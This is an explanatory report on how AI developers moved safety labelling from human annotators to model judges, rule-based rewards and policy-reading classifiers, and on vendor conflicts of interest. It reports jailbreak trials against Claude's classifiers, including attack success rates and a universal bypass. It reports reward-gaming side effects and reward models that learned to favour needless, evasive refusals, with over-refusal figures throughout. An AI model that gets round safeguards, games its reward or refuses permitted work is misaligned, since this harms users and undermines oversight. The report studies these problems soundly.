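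Surge AI's workers tested the result by talking to pairs of models and choosing the better answer. They judged the chatbot trained on AI feedback less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels for harm. The chatbot trained on AI feedback also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that".

The comparison was biased against the human labels, however. Anthropic's earlier harm labels had rewarded evasive replies, but for the new tests the researchers told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasion. The older chatbot was therefore graded under different instructions from those used to train it. Some of the improvement probably came from the better instructions, which human labellers could have followed too.

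The method also has faults. With too much training, the chatbot became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asking the judging model to reason step by step made it overconfident. It assigned probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and chatbots trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers used a crude fix, limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%.

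A principle that favours the "less harmful" answer also leaves the definition of "harmful" to the judging model. That is a problem for a company with a detailed policy, because it may want a brief refusal for one kind of request and a sympathetic reply for another.

### Rule-based rewards

To get that precision, Mu and colleagues split OpenAI's policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it refuses, or that it judges the user. A grader, which is a language model with written instructions and a few examples, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The rules then add to the usual reward for helpfulness:

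$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition, or of a particular combination of propositions, and $w_i$ is its weight.

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the policy requires a short refusal without a lecture. A simplified version of the rules gives a weight of 1 to an answer that refuses without judging the user, ⅓ to one that refuses but judges the user, and −1 to one that complies. The researchers tried these weights in one experiment, with more than three tiers of answers.

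For a refusal that also tells the user to be ashamed, the grader gives probabilities of 0.98 that the answer refuses, 0.90 that it is judgmental and 0.02 that it complies. Multiplying the probabilities each tier requires, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives 0.10 for the top tier, 0.88 for the middle and 0.02 for the bottom. The rule score is 0.10 + 0.88/3 − 0.02, or 0.37. The table compares this answer with two others, using invented helpfulness rewards.

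| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Rule score | Total | Total with rule weights ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.43 | 9.8 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Working malware | 3.0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −7.0 |

With the smaller weights, the malware still gets the highest total because the helpfulness reward outweighs the rules. Making the weights ten times as large corrects the order. Mu and colleagues tried both settings, but for their main results they used a program to fit the weights to model-written answers whose correct order followed from the policy. The program penalised any pair in which the better answer did not score at least 1 point higher. Hand-set weights generally caused more needless refusals than fitted ones.

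The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves, proposition by proposition, to tune the grader's instructions. For comparison, they trained a chatbot on human safety labels. Annotators who had worked with similar policies for months rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. Members of the research team then judged the answers from all the chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

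| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

OpenAI combined the two columns into an F1 score, which was 97.1 for the chatbot trained with rules and 91.7 for the one trained on human labels. The score gives equal weight to unsafe answers and needless refusals. A developer who worried much more about unsafe answers would choose the chatbot trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the safety classifier Llama Guard marked 4.8% of the rule-trained chatbot's answers as unsafe, compared with 1.2% for the chatbot trained on human labels.

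The human labels might also have done better under better instructions. The first chatbot trained on them refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the data on harmless requests included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers repaired the data by adding refusals from a list of about 50, and the table shows the repaired version. Rules avoid this failure because they penalise needless refusals whenever the chatbot produces them during training.

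Rule-based rewards depend heavily on the grader model. On the 518 answers, the largest grader was 94% accurate and the smallest was 44% accurate, which is worse than chance. Chatbots trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests. The method also needs a policy that breaks down into checkable statements. Checking whether a reply contains an apology is much easier than checking whether a reply to a distressed person is wise.

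### Writing a classifier's training data from a policy

Developers can also keep an ordinary classifier and train it on examples written by a model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The process began with a constitution listing permitted and restricted categories. It permitted explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests in every category, then a harmful and a harmless answer to each. Another model removed accidental refusals, and translation and paraphrasing made the examples more varied. Nobody had to label these texts, because the instructions used to write each one determined its label. External contractors supplied ordinary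 harmless requests, which helped reduce false alarms.

OpenAI tried unlabelled synthetic examples in 2022, but they made its classifier worse. The approach may have worked later for Anthropic because Anthropic used much better models to write the text and filtered the results.

The finished system had one classifier for the user's request and another for Claude's answer. The second updated its score after each token (a word or part of a word), so it could stop an answer partway through.

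In a test on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round Claude's safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals, which was not a statistically significant increase. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power.

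Attempts by people were harder to stop than the machine-written ones. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four participants succeeded, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal method, which works reliably across a whole subject.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system to use much less computation. A probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing, now checks every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that reads the request and the answer together. They compared this design with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and two intermediate designs.

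| Design | Computing cost (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Cost is the clearest gain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%.

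Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% of requests to 0.05%. But the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so the change in design reduced refusals by about a third from there. Both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so wrongful refusals were at most 1 in 2,000 requests.

The gain in security is less certain, because testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design. At the rebuilt design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the test questions and rewards between some of the trials.

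These results come from a subject where experts can describe fairly exactly what should be off limits. They don't show that a model could write equally good training data about harassment, where the same words may be a threat from a stranger and a joke from a friend.

### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns only from labelled examples, so changing the rules requires new examples. A policy-reading classifier receives the written policy along with each item, so its operator can change the rules by editing the policy.

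In August 2023, OpenAI described using GPT-4 to label content from a written policy. Policy experts labelled a small set of examples, GPT-4 labelled the same set, and the experts used the disagreements to find unclear wording in the policy. Meta's Llama Guard, released later that year, can also use categories that users supply when they run it, although Meta trained it on a fixed taxonomy.

To see the difference, take the message "People from the north are too lazy to hold a job" and two hate speech policies:

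| Policy supplied with the message | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Prohibits demeaning generalisations about people from any region | Violation |
| Prohibits only threats of violence against listed groups | No violation |

A classifier that gives each message one fixed hate score cannot produce both verdicts unless someone changes its threshold, which would also change its verdicts on many other messages.

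Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their classifier, CoPE, on policies that contradicted one another. For each subject, such as hate speech or self-harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they also changed a definition slightly, for example by removing one protected group. The same text then appeared in training with opposite labels, depending on the policy shown with it. A model that relied on a general sense of what is offensive would get many of these examples wrong, so CoPE had to use the policy.

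To produce the labels, they had one language model reword each policy without changing its meaning. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both wordings to the same texts. People reviewed only the texts whose two labels differed and revised the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. This saves much reading, but nobody checks texts that the tool mislabels under both wordings.

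CoPE has 9 billion parameters, about 1% of the size of the largest models by its makers' estimate. It runs on a single graphics processor and takes under a fifth of a second per item. These are some of its F1 scores, in per cent:

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, makers' own test | 91 | 87 | 74 |
| Sexual content, makers' own test | 89 | 82 | 60 |
| Self-harm, makers' own test | 88 | 88 | 73 |
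| Harassment, makers' own test | 73 | 30 | not published |
| Hate speech, outside test (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 83 |

CoPE's lead nearly disappears on the outside test. Its makers' own tests favour it because their policies and labels resemble its training data, while Llama Guard was trained on different definitions. The scores still support the claim that a small model can match GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at a much lower cost.

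OpenAI released two larger policy-reading models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so a developer can see how they interpreted a rule. They are public implementations of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' correct judgements.

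OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model reads several policies at once and must reach the right verdict under every one. The larger public model succeeded on 46.3% of items, Safety Reasoner on 52.2% and the general model gpt-5-thinking on 43.2%. Moderate performance looks poor on this test because a single wrong verdict fails the whole item. With five policies and independent mistakes, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would succeed on only about 47% of items. On the public test set from OpenAI's 2022 moderation work, both public models had an F1 of 82.9%.

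OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality human-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one when the risk is complex. Its own 2022 project used a similar amount of data, about 60,000 labelled production messages. The advice is credible because OpenAI was admitting a weakness in a product it was releasing. But OpenAI does not give comparative scores or identify the categories it has in mind, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

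Reasoning about every item also takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of total computing on safety reasoning. For biology and self-harm, it therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they flag. These classifiers resemble the ones in its Moderation API, which learn from labelled examples, so the filtering still relies on the older kind of classifier.

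### Tests from 2026

The independent Bluesky study is the best recent evidence on ordinary social media posts. Majumdar and colleagues labelled all 4,000 posts themselves. A random sample of 1,000, of which they judged 2.7% to be harmful, gave these results:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with the full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 with the full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
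| GPT-5.6 with the full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models found five times as many harmful posts as Bluesky did, but nearly half of even Gemini's flags were wrong. Bluesky wrongly flagged no posts in this sample, which some platforms might prefer. The sample contained fewer than 30 harmful posts, so each one changes recall by about four percentage points.

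Gemma 4, which anyone can download, labelled 49 posts a minute when given the full policy. Sama's workers said the company expected them to label up to 250 items in a nine-hour shift, which would take Gemma 4 about five minutes at that rate.

Models given only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's categories flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. Human annotators had also done badly with definitions alone in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

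Training on a fixed taxonomy made a model worse at following someone else's policy. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model Llama 4 had 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. This was a hard test for Llama Guard, which was built to check chatbot conversations rather than social media posts. But Shieldstral, a safety model trained to accept different policies, also did worse than its general counterpart, with an F1 of 0.13 against 0.35.

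Models still have difficulty with long policies that contain exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify every rule that a conversation broke, using policies with about 20 rules each. The best model in June, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts that the model could not have seen before. With 20 rules and independent mistakes, 97% accuracy on each rule would produce the 54.0% score, and about 90% accuracy would produce the 12.9% score. A platform that only needs to know whether a post is acceptable would see fewer errors than these scores suggest.

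Some newer designs give models past decisions instead of rules. *Case as Judge* (November 2026) describes a system whose operators change its policy by updating a library of decided cases, without retraining. The Bluesky study tested a simpler version, in which models received example posts with their labels. Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with written rules, but labelling cost 2.7 times as much. Rules are therefore the better choice when someone can write them clearly.

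### Do model judges repeat old mistakes?

One objection to all these methods is that the judging models were trained on earlier human labels and will repeat the mistakes in those labels faster and on a larger scale. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that moving feedback from people to models could magnify the models' biases.

Some evidence supports the objection. Anthropic's older reward models kept rewarding evasive answers because the workers who labelled their training data had preferred such answers. Those models learned directly from the labels, however, and were not given any principles.

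The results for policy-reading classifiers are more worrying. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took items that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy. The items were now acceptable, so a classifier that relied on the policy should have changed its verdict. A small general model, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to read policies, did so in only 36%. Merely reordering the rules cut DynaGuard's average accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

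This suggests that such models often fall back on a general idea of bad content, though that idea could come from ordinary internet text as easily as from human safety labels. In some cases, another rule in the policy may also have covered the item, which would make the unchanged verdict reasonable. The models were also small, and larger ones may rely more on the policy.

However, written rules have corrected known faults in human labels. When Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on overcautious human data, needless refusals fell by about 16 percentage points. Anthropic used written principles to train a chatbot that was rarely evasive, even though the company's earlier human labels had rewarded evasion.

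None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to train two judges on labels that differ only in one deliberate mistake, then give both a policy that contradicts the mistake. A clear rule can probably override what a model learned from its labels, but the model probably reverts to what it learned where the policy is vague or doesn't cover the case. Sap and colleagues found that annotators marked harmless African American English as offensive. That bias could persist under a written policy, because few policies mention dialect. Majumdar and colleagues did not test for this kind of bias.

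### The work that people still do

People still have to decide the right answers. OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 answers for the rule-based rewards, and three of the Bluesky study's authors settled the labels for 4,000 posts. These sets are smaller than those from the vendor projects, but they matter more, because mistakes in them can give a false picture of whether a model works.

Some items may have no firm answer. The Bluesky annotators agreed well on the posts as a whole, with a kappa of 0.81. When two of the authors looked only at posts on which two models had disagreed and chose the better of the models' decisions, their kappa was 0.27. Models can therefore label the easy majority of items, leaving people with those on which people also disagree.

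Writing the policy has become more demanding. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with ROOST, a group that promotes open safety tools, gives advice on a policy's wording and length. Vague rules are also harder to notice. The Sama employee who could not tell whether a story counted as sexual violence wrote to OpenAI to ask, but a classifier given the same story and rule will normally just return a verdict. Developers have to look for vague rules deliberately, for example by comparing verdicts under two wordings, as CoPE's makers did.

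Audits need people who did not help build the system. Even when a model applies a policy perfectly, the policy can produce bad results, and only someone reading actual decisions will notice. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) automates one kind of check for images by scoring whether a model's verdict on the same image changes when the policy changes. This check still needs correct verdicts for comparison.

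In specialised subjects, experts now do work that general annotators could not. Domain experts reviewed the SafePyramid test twice. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who got past its classifiers in the public trial, while the other 335 participants received no prize. This labour market is very different from that of a labelling office in Nairobi, and it has far fewer paid places.

The evidence is weakest for languages with little written material online. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general-knowledge questions instead of policy decisions. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. A model that understands a language less well will probably misjudge more threats and jokes in it, and only people who speak the language can measure how many.

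## What later AI developers took over from vendor projects

Developers now buy fewer human labels for much of their safety work, but they may still use categories, datasets and checking methods from earlier labelling projects. This influence is easy to overstate, because two companies can decide independently to prohibit hate speech.

A link between a vendor project and a later developer's work is documented if the later developer names what it used. It is probable if nobody acknowledges it but the match is specific and there was a clear route from one project to the other. It is conjectural if the two practices are only similar and something else could explain the similarity. A developer that documents taking something from OpenAI did not necessarily take it from a vendor, since OpenAI wrote its own taxonomy and the vendors' annotators applied it.

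### Categories of harm

Two later lists can be compared with OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) defined six categories for Meta's safety classifier. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defined 12 for a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops tests for AI.

| Subject | OpenAI, 2022 | Llama Guard, 2023 | MLCommons, 2025 |
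|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate | Violence and hate | Hate |
| Violence | Violence | Violence and hate | Violent crimes |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sexual material | Sexual content, with a grade for minors | Sexual content | Sexual content; child sexual exploitation; sex-related crimes |
| Harassment | Harassment | None | Partly under non-violent crimes |
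| Weapons and drugs | None | Guns and illegal weapons; controlled substances | Indiscriminate weapons; non-violent crimes |
| Other crime | None | Criminal planning | Non-violent crimes |
| Information and advice | None | None | Privacy; defamation; intellectual property; specialised advice |

The OpenAI, Llama Guard and MLCommons lists all include hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, but their rules for these categories differ. Under Llama Guard's guidelines, a chatbot's reply to a user who talks about self-harm is inappropriate if it doesn't link to a health service, even if the reply is supportive. MLCommons objects only to replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. OpenAI's taxonomy classes a very graphic account of a murder as undesired, but MLCommons accepts descriptions of violent crime.

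The later lists also cover more ways a chatbot could help someone do harm. OpenAI's classifier, which never had a category for guns and illegal weapons, scored an AUPRC of only 0.035 on Meta's test prompts about them.

Inan and colleagues cite Markov and colleagues' 2022 paper several times, but not as the source of their six categories. They say only that they started from risks "commonly considered" for language models. OpenAI's influence on the categories is therefore conjecture, and almost anyone listing types of harmful text would include the four that appear in both papers.

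MLCommons explains its sources much better. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how the team spent ten weeks reviewing more than 25 taxonomies, 50 datasets, 50 papers and 10 sets of community guidelines, and interviewing 12 experts from civil society. An appendix compares the resulting taxonomy with 17 others, including Llama Guard's and OpenAI's.

MLCommons is documented as having consulted OpenAI's taxonomy, but does not seem to have copied it. According to the appendix, OpenAI had nothing on child sexual exploitation, although Markov and colleagues had given sexual content involving minors its own grade and score. Anyone working closely from their paper would be unlikely to miss this.

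The next link, from MLCommons to Meta, is much firmer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites the MLCommons draft and reports that Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on its 13 categories. All 13 names match. (MLCommons later folded elections into specialised advice, which left 12.) *ExpGuard* (2026) also describes Llama Guard 2's taxonomy as aligned with MLCommons. Meta was not an outsider to the standard, however, because its employees helped write *AILuminate*.

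### Where the 2022 datasets went

To train Llama Guard, Meta reused conversations from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming data, which crowd workers had produced. It kept only the worker's first message from each conversation, had a Llama model write new answers, and had its in-house red team label the prompts and answers. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts with answers, a little over a third of the number of red-teaming attempts in Anthropic's collection. Meta used three quarters of them for training and the rest for testing.

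Meta reused the crowd workers' prompts but not their judgements. Its red team labelled 7,228 of the prompts, or 52%, as safe, even though the workers had been trying to provoke harmful answers. Many workers may have started with something innocent and made the harmful request later in the conversation.

Meta also inherited the workers' choice of subjects. The dataset contains 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 1,750 about violence and hate, but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. A random split would put about 22 of those 89 in the test set, so Llama Guard's AUPRC of 0.842 for self-harm prompts is based on very few examples.

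This is a documented case of vendor labour being used in another developer's safety system. The data may also have indirectly influenced the two AegisGuard classifiers, since *ExpGuard* reports that they began as copies of Llama Guard that their makers trained further. Nobody has measured how much influence the original data still had after that training.

OpenAI's released moderation set, with 1,680 examples, had a different career, as a test. Meta used it to see whether Llama Guard could adapt to someone else's policy:

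| System | AUPRC on OpenAI's set |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own classifier | 0.856 |
| Llama Guard with Meta's categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and a few examples | 0.872 |

The differences are small for a set of this size, but its use is documented, and OpenAI was still reporting scores on it in 2025. Any mistake in the 2022 labels therefore also affected comparisons of later classifiers.

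Vendors' annotators probably supplied those labels. Markov and colleagues write that all their annotators came through data vendors, although OpenAI's researchers could have labelled or corrected a test set themselves. Any claim that some of the labels came from Sama is conjecture. The set mixes web text and model-written text, as Sama's passages reportedly did, but the report about Sama drew on an OpenAI paper, so the match is not independent evidence.

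### Grades, calibration and audits

Developers rarely say where they learned to check labels. One exception is Inan and colleagues, who cite the OpenAI paper for their choice of measure, AUPRC, and so credit OpenAI's researchers rather than a vendor.

Fewer developers have adopted severity grades than their usefulness would suggest. Of the 11 moderation systems Chakrabarti and colleagues compare, only BingoGuard and Mistral's service report severity. Microsoft's Azure service, which they do not include, rates severity in each category as a whole number from 0 to 6. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a dataset with a middle grade, "Needs Caution", which was the majority label for 3,840 of its 29,048 human-labelled examples. For their own models, the researchers counted these as safe. A developer who wants a stricter filter could count them as unsafe without paying for new labels.

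Any link between these grades and OpenAI's is speculative. Social media platforms also use severity scores, to decide which posts to remove automatically and which to send to a human reviewer.

OpenAI used calibration sessions to settle borderline cases and wrote the answers into the instructions. MLCommons gives its annotators eight principles for the same purpose. Under one, characters in a story may say things that the chatbot should not say itself, which would settle the case of "I will kill you" in a thriller. Under another, annotators flag an item for further review when they cannot decide. Two teams could easily have arrived at this sensible practice separately, so here too the link is conjectural.

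Audits have shifted from checking people's labels to checking models' labels. In 2022, OpenAI's auditors used a model to help find the annotators' mistakes. In the MLCommons benchmark, several language models judge each answer and people check a small percentage of the verdicts. Meta used both people and Llama 3 to clean the training data for Llama Guard 3.

### What came from moderation and academic research

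Much of this practice is older than the vendor projects. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that post reviewers on large social media platforms are mostly not allowed to use discretion. Policy teams therefore write precise rules that leave as little as possible to personal judgement and specify when to escalate a case. Platforms with thousands of reviewers needed such rules for the same reason that OpenAI later needed labelling instructions.

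Markov and colleagues acknowledge the moderation systems that YouTube and Reddit had already built. Their method for picking uncertain messages comes from 1994 research, and their method for training on two kinds of text follows a 2018 paper. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for developers, found that almost all the harm taxonomies it covered drew on practitioners' experience, earlier research and exploratory red-teaming.

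MLCommons probably took its prescriptive approach to annotation from academic research. Under the first principle of *AILuminate*, annotators must judge by the policy alone, whatever their personal views. Paul Röttger and Bertie Vidgen, who both worked on *AILuminate*, had described this approach in 2021.

The vendor Scale AI has described its own role modestly. *SEAL* (2023), which announced the company's new safety research lab, says that AI developers typically set their safety guidelines in-house and that Scale's experts apply them. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, published on Scale's blog, Fenkell (2026) wrote that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it". These statements are fairly good evidence, because a company with an interest in claiming credit for safety policy would have had reason to describe a larger role.

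Content moderation and academic research explain later developers' categories and procedures better than vendor work does, but the datasets depended on the people who wrote and labelled the examples. Annotators also had some documented influence on OpenAI's rules through the calibration sessions. OpenAI has not published the revised instructions, so outsiders can't tell which rules changed as a result.

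### From labels to tests

Outside suppliers now affect safety practice more directly by writing the tests. For its benchmark, MLCommons considered more than 25 organisations, invited six to submit full proposals and hired three. These three suppliers wrote two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for developers to practise on and a secret one for official grades. They contributed roughly equal numbers, about 8,000 each.

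The work resembles the red-teaming that crowd workers did for Anthropic, but MLCommons set quotas. Each set has 1,000 prompts in every category, so suicide and self-harm make up one prompt in 12, compared with about one in 157 in Llama Guard's data. MLCommons also did a light check of the prompts it bought, in which 15 volunteers each reviewed 30 to 50 prompts for realism, or at most 750 in total. The suppliers' documented contribution is larger than any that can be shown for labels in the taxonomies, but MLCommons still decided what counted as a hazard.

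Scale AI sought a bigger role in November 2023, when it launched its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL). It argued that developers were each writing slightly different versions of the same safety rules, which made results inconsistent, and that it could build tests for all of them. It hired Summer Yue, who had led research on human feedback for Google's Bard chatbot, to run the lab. Markov and colleagues thank a Summer Yue for comments on their 2022 paper. If this is the same person, she may have brought some of OpenAI's methods to Scale, but an acknowledgement is weak evidence of that.

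In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside company authorised to test models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. The institute and SEAL would jointly develop tests in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Testing was voluntary, and according to Scale, developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute.

The government has since renamed the institute CAISI. By May 2026 it had agreements directly with developers to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It can therefore get access to models without going through a company that sells data to their developers. Scale has continued to seek evaluation work, and signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025. In March 2026 it expanded SEAL into a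 broader research group. Liu (2026), in *Introducing Scale Labs*, writes that leading developers cite SEAL's benchmarks in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

### Testing one's own customers

Scale's first public rankings covered 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*. They measured coding, Spanish, instruction following and school mathematics rather than safety. Google, Meta and OpenAI were Scale customers, so it was grading models it had been paid to help improve.

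A vendor may go easy on a customer to keep a contract, but its tests can also favour that customer without any dishonesty. Suppose two chatbots would each fail 10% of all harmful requests, and a vendor that sold training data to one of the developers tests both on 1,000 prompts. If 200 of those prompts happen to resemble the training data, the customer's chatbot might fail only 2% of them and 10% of the other 800. It would then fail 84 prompts while its rival fails 100. The customer's chatbot would look 16% safer, although it is no better on requests unlike the data it trained on.

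Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them but doesn't solve this problem, because the vendor still knows both the questions and the data it sold.

A vendor can also profit from a bad result. Scale AI launched its rankings together with a commercial platform for analysing and improving models, and a developer that learns of a weakness there may buy data to fix it. The prospect of such sales would make scores too low, whereas fear of losing a contract would make them too high, so an outsider cannot tell which way the scores are biased, or whether they are biased at all.

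MLCommons has some useful safeguards. It uses several models as judges because a single one might favour its own developer's systems, and it keeps secret which models it uses so that nobody can tune a chatbot for the test with them. It also owns the prompts that its suppliers wrote. But employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia, which have an interest in the results just as vendors do, helped to design the benchmark.

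### Meta buys into Scale

The conflict worsened in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. The shares are non-voting, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. From then on, Scale's chatbot rankings compared its largest investor's models with those of competitors.

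Rivals' more immediate worry was that Meta might learn about their plans. Labelling instructions and test prompts can reveal what a developer is trying to build and where its current model fails. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, told the Federal Trade Commission in its *FTC Letter on Meta Scale transaction* (2025) that the deal was turning a neutral supplier into a captive one, and that Wang's two roles created a direct path for information between the companies.

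Scale AI responded to such concerns by saying that it kept each customer's data separate, that Wang would take no part in daily operations, and that its rules required directors to step aside when they had a conflict of interest. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that Meta had "no preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). These precautions were reasonable, but customers had to rely on Scale's assurances that they were in place. Wang has since become Scale's chairman while serving as Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

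OpenAI at first signalled that it would keep working with Scale. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company did not want to "ice the ecosystem" over acquisitions. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was ending the work. Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that it did so because it had concluded, over the previous six to 12 months, that it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide for reasoning models and agents. It had turned increasingly to newer suppliers such as Mercor, which finds experts to help train models.

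OpenAI did not give Meta's stake in Scale as a reason for ending their work together. Its account is credible because Forbes had earlier reported that the work had been winding down for months. The deal may still have sped up the ending, and Friar's remark suggests that OpenAI had not decided to stop working with Scale entirely when Meta invested. Reuters, quoting unnamed sources, reported that Google also planned to leave. Fortune (2025) described Google as Scale's largest customer.

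In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that prepares data for AI laboratories as it turned towards companies and governments, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). Selling less data to the developers it tests would reduce one conflict of interest, but Meta's stake in Scale would remain another.

### China's annotation standard

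In the United States and Europe, developers and vendors mostly settle labelling practice by contract, but China regulates it. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers who label data to write clear, workable rules, train their annotators and check samples of the labels for accuracy.

The Chinese national standard GB/T 45674-2025 took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers the security of labelling platforms, the rules given to annotators, the annotators and the checking of their work, along with ways to assess each. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but a developer that follows it can more easily show that it meets the Interim Measures.

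In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that turned ordinary vendor practices into requirements. Annotators must pass a test before they start, and developers must allow them enough time for each task. Nobody may both label and review items in the same task. Developers can check just a sample of the labels that teach a model to do something useful, but a reviewer must approve every label meant to make it safe. By comparison, OpenAI's audits in 2022 covered 20 items per category at a time.

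These procedures work for any policy. The Chinese list of risks includes discrimination and commercial violations, but it begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. An annotator who follows the instructions perfectly will help suppress political speech as reliably as they help suppress threats.

Any influence from the OpenAI or Anthropic projects is conjecture. Entry tests, written rules and second readers were standard in the labelling trade well before 2022, and the drafters could have learned them from China's own large annotation industry.
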